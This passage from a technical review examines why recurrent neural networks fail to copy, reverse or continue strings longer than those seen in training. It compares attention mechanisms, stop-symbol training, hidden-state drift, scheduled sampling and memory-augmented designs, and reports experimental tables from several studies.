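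On the basic lookup task, location attention worked much better than the existing types of attention, the best of which fell from 100% to 0% accuracy when the inputs became three symbols longer. Its outputs were always correct up to the point where they stopped, but the decoder often wrote the stop symbol too early, so full-sequence accuracy still fell. One harder variant reversed the order of the tables, and the other put irrelevant tables before the relevant ones. There, a mixture of location and content attention got at most 40% of outputs fully right with one extra table and 5% with two.

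Ray Chowdhury and Caragea developed the idea further and tested it on copying. They trained networks on 10,000 strings of 5 to 10 digits. The networks had the same recurrent encoder and decoder but different attention between the two. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, including the stop symbol, for inputs of 15, 30 and 100 digits. Each figure is the median of five runs.

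| Attention | Copying | Reversal | Repeating digits | Removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 19.1 / 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0 / 0 |
| Relative | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 43.1 / 0 / 0 | 75.9 / 0 / 0 |
| Location | 99.8 / 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 0 / 0 | 79.6 / 0 / 0 | 99.4 / 58.8 / 0 |
| Relative, reversible | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 33.4 / 0 / 0 | 69.8 / 0 / 0 |
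| One-step | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.1 / 0 / 0 |
| Monotonic | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 98.8 |

Content attention copied no 15-digit strings correctly in the median run. The edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an output, averaged 6.1 for 15 digits, 21 for 30 and 90.7 for 100, each about nine less than the length of the string. A network that wrote about nine correct digits and then stopped would produce these numbers, and the training strings had at most ten digits.

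Relative attention adds to each score a term that depends on the distance between the input position and the output step. In copying, this distance is always zero, because each output digit matches the input digit at the same position. In reversal, it changes at every step. To reverse four digits, the decoder needs the fourth digit at step one, the third at step two and so on, so the distances are 3, 1, −1 and −3. With 100 digits they start at 99, which never occurred in training. The reversible version solves this by letting the network reverse the list of encoder states and then copy from it.

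In the third task, the network writes each digit one, three or five times, depending on the digit, so the distance between an output digit and the input digit it copies depends on the digits that came before. One-step attention handles this by staying where it is or moving one place to the right. It cannot undo the repetition in the fourth task, because it would have to skip several digits at once. Monotonic attention can take larger steps, but only forwards.

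### Whether writing one symbol at a time is the obstacle

These results show that attention can help even though the model remains autoregressive. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's encoder is a GRU that reads the string in both directions, and their decoder is a left-to-right GRU. The decoder receives its own last symbol as input, picks the most probable next symbol and has to produce the stop symbol itself, so it is as autoregressive as Wang's. With one-step attention, the model copied 2,000 test strings of 100 digits with 100% accuracy, which means practically no errors in about 200,000 output symbols.

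The bidirectional encoder cannot explain the success either, because the networks with content attention also had one and scored 0%. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's experiment also differed from Wang's in its development set, which had strings of 10 to 15 digits, most of them longer than any in the training set. Wang's development strings had only trained lengths. The longer strings may have helped the successful networks, but they cannot explain why the others failed, because all the networks used the same development set.

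The rows of the table differ in the error rate per symbol on long strings. This is especially clear for the location-attention network, because its scores at 15 and 30 digits come from separate tests. It copied 99.8% of the 15-digit strings correctly, which implies an error rate of about 0.013% per symbol. At that rate, it would have copied 99.6% of the 30-digit strings correctly, but it copied none.

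The equations in Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's version suggest why copying fails on longer strings. The network multiplies the previous position by a learned gate between 0 and 1 before it moves. The gate must be 1 to copy correctly, but a continuously adjustable gate only comes close. A gate of 0.99 moves the position back by 1% of its distance from the beginning of the string. This error is harmless near the end of a 10-digit string, where it is less than a tenth of a digit, but near the end of a 100-digit string it is about a whole digit, and the decoder copies the wrong digit.

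One-step attention does not have this gate. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea added it back, along with a learned constant that can also shift the position, copying accuracy stayed at 100% for 15 digits but fell to 1.4% for 30 and to 0% for 100.

Wang's formula still holds when the error rate is constant, but autoregressive decoding does not guarantee a constant rate. In these experiments, the error rate depended on whether the attention mechanism could still locate the next digit.

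### What the designers had to build in

Designers built parts of these solutions into the attention mechanism. Location attention and its successors supply the input length and the size of one step, so the network does not have to learn to count. They also keep a record of the last position. One-step attention further restricts the position to staying in place or moving forward by one, and adds the option of reversing the encoder states.

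Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also switched off content matching for the tasks in the table. When they mixed it back into one-step attention, copying accuracy at 15 digits fell from 100% to 2.6%. The mechanism calculates its last position from the combined weights, so a wrong content match shifts the starting point for the next step. When they calculated the last position from the location weights alone, accuracy returned to 100% at all three lengths, even with content matching on.

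Each built-in assumption helps only where it suits the task. Monotonic attention did best on the copying tasks because it can take larger steps, but this ability seems to have hurt it on lookup tables. There, monotonic attention got 98% of outputs right on inputs of length 9 and 29.9% on inputs of length 11, while one-step attention got 100% right at both lengths. None of the mechanisms could learn to retrieve the digit at a given index from strings longer than those in training.

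The advantage also shrinks on tasks that resemble language. In SCAN, the network translates simple commands, such as "look and run right", into sequences of actions. On its test of longer outputs, content attention scored 17.6% on average and one-step attention mixed with content attention scored 29.5%, with large differences between runs. In CFQ, the network translates English questions into database queries. Plain content attention scored highest on its length test, with 62.1%, compared with 60.7% for the one-step mixture and 44.8% for the mixture with the original location attention. Tracking position helps less here because the word in the question that the network needs next is not always one place to the right of the last one it used.

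## Hidden states, the stop symbol and changes to training

Position-tracking attention is a design change that helped recurrent networks copy longer strings. Other researchers kept ordinary designs and changed the training instead, and some also examined the hidden states to find out why the networks fail on long strings.

A network can reach an unfamiliar hidden state by making a mistake and feeding it back, or by running for more steps than it ever did in training. Only the second can explain low full-sequence accuracy, because a mistake that is fed back affects only later outputs, and the sequence is already wrong by then.

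### Learning when to stop

To handle longer strings, a network has to write the right symbols and stop in the right place. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested whether learning to stop makes it harder to write the right symbols. (EOS, short for "end of sequence", is the usual name for the stop symbol.) They trained some networks on strings that ended in a stop symbol and others on the same strings without one.

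Their simplest task used strings of nested brackets of two kinds, such as ([]), with a limit on how many could be open at once. An LSTM read each string and predicted the next bracket, with no separate encoder and decoder. Wherever a bracket could close, the network was counted as correct if it gave the right closing bracket more than 80% of the total probability it gave to closing brackets. The score is the share of these places where the network was correct, averaged over the distances between an opening bracket and its partner. All the networks scored perfectly at trained lengths. The table gives the median of five runs on strings about ten times longer.

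| Maximum depth | Trained lengths | Test lengths | With stop symbol | Without stop symbol | Without stop symbol, random cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The test did not require the networks to stop, so stopping too early cannot explain the low scores in the fourth column. Those networks either gave the wrong closing bracket a higher probability than the right one or gave the right one too low a probability.

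Every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets were more common near the maximum length, and even a network without a stop symbol could benefit from keeping track of its position. Newman and colleagues removed this clue by cutting a random number of symbols from the end of each training string. The last column shows the effect of this further change.

They also plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variance, which captured 62% to 68% of the total. The states formed clusters according to which brackets were open, so merging each cluster into a single state would give something like a finite automaton. In the networks with a stop symbol, the clusters were elongated, and the hidden state moved from one end of a cluster towards the other as the string went on. Newman and colleagues call these clusters length manifolds. On longer strings,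 the states piled up at the ends of the clusters or left them. Without a stop symbol, the states did not spread out this way at trained lengths and did so only partly on longer strings.

Newman and colleagues suggest that the networks spread out their states by position to predict the stop symbol. At depth 6, for example, the stop symbol came only after at least 184 brackets, so a network could predict it better by tracking how many it had read.

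A network without a stop symbol is of little use on its own, because something else has to end its output. For brackets, a linear classifier predicted from the hidden state whether a string could end, with at least 92% accuracy on the long strings. Deciding when to stop is harder in copying, because the right place depends on the length of the input. Still, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's network with one-step attention wrote its own stop symbol and copied 100 digits perfectly, so learning to stop does not always prevent length generalisation.

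### Longer action sequences in SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task that involves turning commands into actions. "Jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times, which makes eight actions. Adding "thrice" makes it 24. SCAN has 20,910 commands of up to nine words, and each has exactly one correct output of up to 48 actions.

When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random, their best network got 99.8% of the unseen ones right. They then trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best network, a small GRU with attention, got 20.8% right.

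Many of the model's errors came from stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni blocked the stop symbol until the output had the correct length, accuracy rose to 60.2%. Accuracy still fell from 95.76% for outputs of 24 actions to 22.8% for outputs of 48. If the error rate per action had been constant, accuracy at 48 actions would have been 0.9576², or about 92%. But the longest commands also combine more difficult phrases, so length may not account for the whole difference.

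The training set in this division of the data, or length split, also contains no commands of the form "walk around left thrice", because they need at least 24 actions. About 80% of the test commands include such a phrase. Newman and colleagues, citing *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018), say that networks need enough examples of a phrase type to do well on SCAN, so they added splits with higher limits on the length of the training outputs. The table shows the share of longer outputs that a two-layer LSTM without attention got entirely right in some of these splits.

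| Longest training output | With stop symbol | With stop symbol, correct length supplied | Without stop symbol, correct length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 26 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 28 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 33 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the original split, supplying the correct length raised accuracy by only 2 points, but training without the stop symbol raised it by another 43. With a limit of 24 actions, most of the gain came from supplying the length. Premature stopping and the effect of the stop symbol on training both reduce accuracy, and how much each contributes depends on the split.

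Newman and colleagues give "look around left thrice" as an example from the original split. The network with a stop symbol wrote the first 16 actions correctly and then made an error, while the network without one wrote all 24 correctly. The seventeenth action is still within the trained output lengths, so the error was probably due more to the unfamiliar phrase than to length.

Plots of the decoder's hidden states differed from those for brackets. Once the stop symbol became the most probable output, the hidden state stayed in one cluster, which Newman and colleagues call a length attractor. When they forced the network to continue past that point, it tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. Networks trained without a stop symbol had no such cluster, and their hidden states kept moving between clusters for different actions. The hidden state also got stuck when the decoder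 was given the correct earlier actions, so the network's own mistakes cannot have been the cause.

If tracking length causes models to fail on longer strings, networks that count badly should do better on them. Newman and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small GRU's 60.2%, since GRUs count less well than LSTMs. Wang's simple RNN, which repeated its input far beyond the trained output length without counting the copies, may be a similar case.

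The effect was much weaker in translation from German to English. Newman and colleagues trained LSTMs on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and tested them on longer ones. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Choosing the best length for each output raised the scores by about 3 to 4.5 points. With lengths chosen this way, training without a stop symbol changed the scores by only +0.5, +0.8 and −0.2 points. Newman and colleagues had removed the final punctuation, but they suspect that sentences contain other clues to their length.

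### Hidden states never visited in training

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose a more general explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis, in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. Training on sequences of length T covers only the hidden states that arise in the first T steps. The model may handle later states badly if they differ from these, especially after long training has fitted it closely to the earlier ones.

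They tested this on modern recurrent language models such as Mamba and gated linear attention, which update their state by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, and Aₜ and Bₜ do not depend on the old state. The new state is therefore a linear function of the old one, unlike in an LSTM. These models also have no separate encoder and decoder. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu expect other recurrent models to behave similarly but did not test them.

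In a version of Mamba-2 trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the values in the hidden state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. A few parts of the state accounted for the increase. Another Mamba-2 model began to fail on longer texts only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size, which fits the idea that models overfit to the states that occur in training.

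Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave trained Mamba-2 models another 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state in place of the usual zeros. The table shows how well models of three sizes predicted text beyond the trained length afterwards.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a fixed spread | slightly better | still failed | still failed |
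| Random noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | much better | much better | still failed |
| Final state from an unrelated sequence | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Final state from the preceding part of the same text | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |

The last two methods worked on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens. With 500 steps, starting from the final state of an unrelated sequence extended this to 128,000. The methods worked better the more closely their starting states resembled those the model reaches on long texts, which supports the hypothesis. Using an unrelated sequence worked as well as using the preceding text, so the models did not need to learn from long texts themselves.

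The gain was smaller in copying. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained Mamba-2 models from scratch on a million sequences of length 50 to 100 and tested them at length 300. The share of correct characters rose from 27% to 47% when training sequences started from the final states of other sequences. Even then, the models probably copied almost no sequence completely. A language model can often predict the next word after forgetting the distant past, but a copying model has to store every character. Starting from another sequence's final state exposes the model to the states that occur in long runs, but doesn't train it to store 300 characters.

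The approach has also worked with LSTMs. In *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models*, Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019) trained a speech recogniser built from LSTMs on voice searches that lasted about six seconds on average. On synthesised audiobook passages of about a minute, its word error rate was 49.0%, mostly because it left words out. Starting half of the training examples from the final state of another example reduced this to 16.2%, and starting from random noise reduced it to 30.8%. Performance on voice searches hardly changed. On YouTube videos, which also sounded different from the training data, the error rate fell only from 69.1% to 61.7%.

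In *LongSSM*, Shida Wang (2024), who is not the Wang of the copying experiments, trained a Mamba model on passages of only 32 tokens, carrying the state over from the preceding text. The model kept working up to 32,768 tokens, while one whose state started from zeros had difficulty beyond 1,024. However, the training passages had to stay in their original order, the model did worse on shuffled test text, and training a larger model of another type became unstable.

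An encoder-decoder model would need a different version of the method. Its encoder could start from another string's final state, but its decoder already starts from the encoder's last state, which has to contain the string to copy. None of these experiments tested the method on a recurrent encoder-decoder.

### Training on the model's own outputs

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed moving gradually from teacher forcing towards free running. At each training step, the decoder receives at random either the correct previous symbol or one of its own predictions. The probability of receiving the correct symbol starts high and falls as the model improves.

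Scheduled sampling improved image captioning and sentence parsing, but replacing the correct symbols with the model's own predictions from the start of training gave very poor results on both tasks. Captions have many acceptable versions, and neither task was scored by exact match. A speech experiment is more informative, because Bengio and colleagues measured errors both with the correct previous labels as input and in ordinary decoding. An LSTM labelled each short slice of a recording with its sound, and the error rates are the percentages of slices labelled wrongly.

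| Chance of receiving the correct previous label, from start to end of training | Errors given the correct history | Errors in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| 90% to 50% | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| 50% to 0% | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| 25% to 0% | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Always 0% | 34.6 | 35.8 |

Training the network on its own labels made it better at continuing after mistakes, but more than doubled its error rate when the earlier labels were correct. Full-sequence accuracy depends only on the error rate after correct labels, so the same effects in copying would raise the overlap rate and lower the share of perfect copies.

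Copying may not show the same trade-off, however. Neighbouring slices of speech usually have the same label, so a network that always receives the correct previous label can rely on it too much. In a random string, the previous letter only helps the decoder find its place. If that letter is sometimes wrong in training, the decoder has to find its place another way, which might make its first error either more or less likely.

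Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, raised a more basic objection. Suppose a model with no input must generate "ab" and "cd" equally often. If training replaces the a in "ab" with c but keeps b as the correct next symbol, the model learns that b can follow c. If this happens often enough, the best strategy is to ignore the first symbol and treat b and d as equally likely, which is wrong. Huszár proved that even unlimited data would not correct this.

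For exact string functions, the correct function still has the lowest loss under scheduled sampling, so the proof is not an objection to using it there. When the task is to copy "ab", for example, the second letter should be b whatever the decoder wrote first. But Huszár also argued that scheduled sampling encourages a network to ignore its earlier outputs and use its hidden state as a simple position counter. A copying network could then rely more on a counter that may fail beyond the trained lengths.

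Lake and Baroni's SCAN networks received their own outputs half the time during training and still failed on longer action sequences. The results do not show whether this helped, because Lake and Baroni did not compare it with pure teacher forcing.

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Professor Forcing* that scheduled sampling still needs a correct target at every step, so it cannot train a network beyond the lengths in its data. Their method lets the network run freely and trains a second network to distinguish its hidden states from those under teacher forcing. The first network learns to make the two kinds of state indistinguishable.

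They trained networks on handwriting sequences of 50 pen movements, then used them to generate sequences of 1,000. Volunteers preferred the samples from professor forcing in 77% of comparisons. This suggests that training networks to run for longer can help, but the volunteers were judging how natural the writing looked, and there was no single correct sequence. In speech synthesis, the method made no difference when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps, as all of Wang's copying outputs are.

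### Plots, probes and interventions

Lamb and colleagues also plotted hidden states from a network that generated singing. At step 500, the states from ordinary teacher forcing and free running occupied separate regions, but these regions largely overlapped after training with professor forcing. The plot shows that feeding a network its own outputs can take it into unfamiliar states, but this happens too late to explain the first mistake in a greedy copy.

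Plots can also miss much of what happens in a network. In SCAN, the two plotted directions captured only 28% to 30% of the variance, so states that seem to have stopped may still be moving in other directions. In translation, they captured 3%. Newman and colleagues' comparisons give stronger evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result. The comparisons establish that the stop symbol harmed length generalisation on brackets and SCAN, but not that the elongated clusters or the attractor did the harm, since removing the symbol may have changed the networks in other ways too.

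The values in Mamba-2's state grow as it drifts, but their size does not seem to cause the failure. After the model was trained with other sequences' final states as its starting states, its state was larger than before at almost every position, yet it handled long texts. This training stopped the state from changing much beyond the trained length, which fits the unexplored states hypothesis better.

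A more direct test is to change a trained network's hidden state but not its weights. Csordás, Manning and colleagues did this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), using GRUs that read and then repeated up to nine symbols. They looked for a separate part of the state for each position, then replaced that part with the corresponding part from another string. If a part stores the third symbol, replacing it should change only the third symbol of the output. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the network wrote the predicted string almost every time. With 64 numbers, it almost never did, even though it repeated 97% of strings correctly when its state was left unchanged.

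The small networks had learned to store all the symbols in the same part of the state at different strengths. Roughly, the state for "abc" might be the vector for a, plus a tenth of the vector for b, plus a hundredth of the vector for c. The decoder writes the strongest symbol, a, and receives it as its next input, which lets it subtract a from the state and leaves b as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues tested this by taking the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaling it to the strength for a given position, and adding it to the state. The network wrote the predicted string 87% of the time.

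In this code, the network reads its memory partly by feeding each output back in as input. A linear probe that tried to read all the symbols from the state at once failed on the small networks, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time succeeded almost perfectly. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the information is missing from the state.

An intervention can control a network's output without showing that the network itself uses the code being tested. For example, changing the strengths worked on 94% to 95% of strings in the two largest networks, even though those networks had a separate part of the state for each position.

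Csordás and colleagues did not test strings longer than nine symbols. A network with nine separate parts may have nowhere to put a tenth symbol, while one that stores symbols at different strengths might store the tenth too weakly to read. Repeating the interventions on longer strings could show whether the later symbols never enter the state or the decoder cannot retrieve them from it.

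## Recurrent networks that stay correct far beyond their training lengths

Some recurrent networks stay correct on strings hundreds or thousands of times longer than any in their training data, though they too learned by gradient descent from short examples. Most of them encounter no situation in long strings that they did not already encounter in short ones. Either the task needs only a small, fixed amount of memory, or the designers added a memory that grows with the string and that the network can use the same way at every point.

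### Copying each letter as it arrives

In one of the most extreme examples, Wang trained three stepwise recurrent networks to copy strings. A stepwise network writes one output symbol for each input symbol it reads and has no separate decoder. These networks had hidden states of only four numbers. The simple RNN had 244 parameters, the GRU 316 and the LSTM 352, while the encoder-decoder models in Wang's main experiments had between 1.2 and 4.2 million. Wang trained the stepwise networks in much the same way as the larger models, but with a learning rate 20 times higher.

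All three networks copied 10,000 random strings of 10,000 letters without an error. That is 100 million letters, so each network's error rate on such strings is almost certainly below 3 per 100 million letters.

This kind of copying requires much less of a network than encoder-decoder copying does. To copy "abc", a stepwise network reads a and writes a, then reads b and writes b, and so on. The right output depends only on the letter it has just read, so it doesn't have to remember earlier letters or find its place in a stored string. It also doesn't have to decide when to stop, because the output ends when the input does. It only has to keep traces of earlier letters from outweighing the current one.

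Wang calls the experiment a proof of concept and the result unsurprising. A stepwise network, like a one-way transducer, cannot reverse a string. Still, the result shows that a recurrent network can apply the same learned function 10,000 times without becoming less reliable, so the number of steps alone does not cause the failure on long strings.

### Hidden states that merge into an automaton

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on running parity, a task that requires memory. The network reads zeros and ones and has to output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can do this with two states, switching at every 1 and staying put at every 0. Some of the trained networks remained correct on strings of 10,000 symbols, the longest tested.

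To see how this happened, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network at each stage of training. They treated each distinct hidden state as one state of the automaton. If two strings leave the network in exactly the same hidden state, it will respond identically to whatever comes next, so they share an automaton state.

In one example, a network with 100 recurrent units was trained on all strings of up to ten symbols. At first, the automaton had few states and gave random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network had memorised each answer separately. Once the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, until every new symbol led to an existing state. Around this point, the error on longer strings dropped suddenly at every length, because these strings no longer took the network into the unfamiliar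 hidden states that can make networks fail on long inputs.

The states merge because nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. For example, the strings 11 and 1111 both contain an even number of ones, so they need the same output after any given continuation. If the network already handles 11 correctly but not 1111, moving the hidden state for 1111 closer to the one for 11 also moves the predictions for 1111 closer to the correct ones, so gradient descent may bring the two states together.

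In the model that van Rossem and Saxe derive from this idea, two strings merge only if they need the same output after every continuation in the training data and if

C < N × G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between two hidden states, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design.

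For example, if G is 0.5 and n is 0, the right-hand side is 8N for strings of three symbols and 256N for strings of eight. Merging is therefore easier for longer strings, but also needs enough data and small enough initial weights. The experiments agreed with these conditions. All 103,460 pairs that merged needed the same outputs from then on, and merging began only above a certain string length. In one comparison, every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough.

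The model covers only pairs of hidden states that are already close together, and some pairs that could have merged never did. The extra states did no harm, because they behaved the same way as other states. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on tasks from randomly generated automata and with a different activation function.

An encoder-decoder model without attention cannot copy strings of every length, even if its states are merged, because it needs a different state for each string and the number of states is limited. In stepwise copying, all strings of letters can share one state.

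### Fixed memory does not guarantee success

Ordinary recurrent networks often generalise on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but not always. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained several kinds of network on 21 tasks that a finite automaton can solve. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500. The LSTM scored 100.0% on 15 of the tasks and the simple RNN on 10, with scores averaged over three runs and rounded to one decimal place.

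The simple RNN and the LSTM failed on different tasks. In cycle navigation, the input is a series of steps forward, backward or in place on a circle of five positions, and the network must name the final position. The simple RNN scored 100.0% and the LSTM 60.3%. On the task of deciding whether the first and last symbols matched, the LSTM scored 100.0% and the simple RNN 77.4%.

An LSTM might solve cycle navigation on short strings by keeping a running total of the steps in its cell state instead of cycling through five states. On longer strings, the total could reach values it never had in training. That would explain the result, but the accuracy scores alone cannot confirm it.

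### Adding a stack, a queue or a tape

A network that copies or reverses a string has more to remember as the string gets longer, so several groups have given recurrent networks a memory that grows too. Grefenstette and colleagues, whose plain LSTM copied almost no strings of 65 to 128 symbols, connected LSTMs to a stack or a queue. A stack returns the most recent item first, and a queue the oldest. Gradient descent needs operations that can change gradually, so the network can add or remove part of an item, and reading returns a blend of the items next in line.

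On strings longer than those they were trained on, the LSTM with a queue copied perfectly and the LSTM with a stack reversed perfectly. Each network can use the same memory operation at the hundredth letter as at the third.

However, a network with a stack may not learn to use it this way. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) found that some networks learned sensible stack procedures for tasks such as reversal, but more complex networks often used the stack as unstructured memory and reached only approximate solutions.

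In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) compared networks with different kinds of memory on fifteen tasks. They trained the networks on lengths up to 40 and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. One network had a stack, and another had a tape, a row of memory cells it could move along while reading and writing. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for the best of 30 runs, from He and Wu's *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. Guessing gives about 50% on most of these tasks.

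| Task | LSTM | Network with stack | Network with tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cycle navigation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Writing a string twice | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Writing every second symbol, then the rest | 55.6 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Binary multiplication | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sorting | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

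The results mostly depend on whether the memory suits the task. As with the formal languages earlier, a stack suits reversing a string but not writing it twice. The tape network could return to the start of the string, and its designers made this easier by letting it jump a distance equal to the input length. Sorting is an exception. The LSTM, which had no added memory, did best, perhaps by counting how often each symbol occurred. A score of 99.3% per symbol still allows several errors in a string of 500 symbols.

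These results are the best of many runs, so they show what a network can learn rather than what it usually learns. On cycle navigation, for example, the LSTM's best run was perfect, but its average in Pert and colleagues' experiment was 60.3%.

### Failure without output feedback

The LSTM's failure to write a string twice also suggests that the problem can occur without autoregression. As Wang notes, Delétang and colleagues' networks did not receive their own outputs as input. After the input string, they read a series of identical placeholder symbols and wrote one output symbol for each. A wrong output therefore could not affect any later step. The number of placeholders also fixed the length of the output, so the network did not have to learn when to stop.

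The LSTM still got only 57.6% of the symbols right. If it computed some symbols correctly and guessed the rest, it computed about 15% of all symbols. This error rate per symbol is high, so the failure is not just a small error rate compounding over a long output.

Removing output feedback is therefore not enough to make an ordinary recurrent network generalise, and recurrent networks with position-based attention copied 100 digits perfectly while feeding their outputs back. However, the LSTM's failure may have as much to do with memory as with length. When He and Wu repeated the test, none of their LSTMs learned to write strings twice, even at the trained lengths.

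### Reading positions and reading matches

He and Wu propose a general explanation of when short examples can determine what a network does on long ones. They distinguish two kinds of information, coordinates and coincidences. A coordinate is a quantity, such as a position or a count, that keeps taking new values as the input grows. A coincidence is whether two things match, which has the same two possible answers at every length.

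A network can reverse a string in either of two ways. One network might store each letter under its position number and look up the positions in descending order. If its training strings had at most 40 letters, nothing in training determined what it should do at position 41. Another network might move a counter forward by one for each letter it reads. To write each letter, it retrieves the one it stored when the counter last had its current value, then moves the counter back by one. The counter reaches higher values on longer strings, but the network receives only the retrieved letter, not the counter's value.

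He and Wu prove that if a network's answers depend on a coordinate, another network exists that behaves identically on all the training strings but answers differently on some longer one. They construct it by changing the original network's answers only at values of the coordinate that never occurred in training.

Suppose a network reads only matches and the current symbol, and has finitely many internal states and possible memory records. It can encounter only finitely many situations, so there are only finitely many rules it could be following. Each wrong rule fails on some string. So there is a fixed length such that if any network of this kind is correct on all strings up to that length, it is correct on every string its memory can hold.

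Neither proof establishes what a network will learn in training. A network that uses positions may still learn the right rule, and the training strings may have to be very long to rule out every wrong rule. The distinction fits the earlier results on relative attention, which succeeded at copying but failed at reversal, where longer strings produce distances that never occurred in training.

### A machine that sees only matches

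He and Wu built a network on this principle. Its controller, a GRU, moves three counters but cannot read them. At every step, the network stores a record with the counters' current values, and it can retrieve the latest record whose stored values match the current ones. Each counter combines five smaller cycles with periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, so it takes 2,310 distinct values before repeating.

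They trained this network, LSTMs and two versions of the Transformer on Delétang and colleagues' fifteen tasks, three times each, with lengths up to 40. In the table, a run counts as fitted if it got at least 99% of symbols right near the top of the trained range, and as generalising if its average accuracy at lengths 41 to 500 was also at least 99%.

| Network | Runs | Fitted the trained lengths | Also generalised |
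|---|---|---|---|
| He and Wu's network | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 45 | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 90 | 19 | 0 |

The twelve successful LSTM runs came from four tasks. Three were parity, comparing the first and last symbols, and evaluating an expression without brackets modulo 5. In the fourth, the network had to find a missing symbol in a string of zeros and ones written twice. It can do this without remembering the string, because a string written twice always has an even number of ones. The missing symbol is therefore 1 if the number of visible ones is odd, so the task reduces to parity.

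The other seven LSTM runs that fitted were on cycle navigation, sorting and arithmetic with brackets, and none generalised. No LSTM run fitted reversal, so that task does not count against the LSTM in the last column. He and Wu's network also had up to six attempts per run to fit the training lengths, compared with three for the others.

Their network solved five tasks that no LSTM or Transformer solved, including reversal, writing a string twice and binary addition. In every reversal run, a counter moved forward during reading and back during writing. In every run that learned to write a string twice, a counter returned to zero when writing began and then moved forward again. Without access to the stored records, the network did no better than chance on these tasks, even at the trained lengths. On five other tasks, including binary multiplication and sorting five kinds of symbol, no run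 succeeded even at the trained lengths.

The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from changes to this network. He and Wu replaced exact matching with graded matching, which also blended in records whose counter values nearly matched. All fifteen runs still fitted the training lengths, but at length 500 accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the four tasks that required stored records. Arithmetic without brackets was unaffected. Ordinary attention also blends near matches, which may be one reason it becomes unreliable on long strings.

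He and Wu also tried giving the controller the number of the current step. On reversal, it did not use the number and was still perfect at length 500. On arithmetic without brackets, all three runs came to rely on the number, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. They could detect this reliance on short strings alone by shifting the step number, which changed none of the answers on reversal but 33% to 55% of those on arithmetic.

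The training strings also have to be long enough to include every situation in the procedure. In binary addition, this takes nine symbols because of the carries. Networks trained on strings of up to ten symbols fitted their training data but got none of 256 sums of 100-bit numbers right. When trained on strings of up to 20 symbols, they got at least 99.2% right. Reversal can be learned from much shorter strings. After training on strings of at most five symbols, all three networks reversed a string of a million symbols without error when He and Wu gave them larger counters.

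Beyond the range of the counters, reversal fails in a predictable way. If a counter repeats after L values and the string has n symbols, the first L outputs are right and the rest retrieve the wrong symbol, which is right half the time by chance. The expected share of correct symbols is

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

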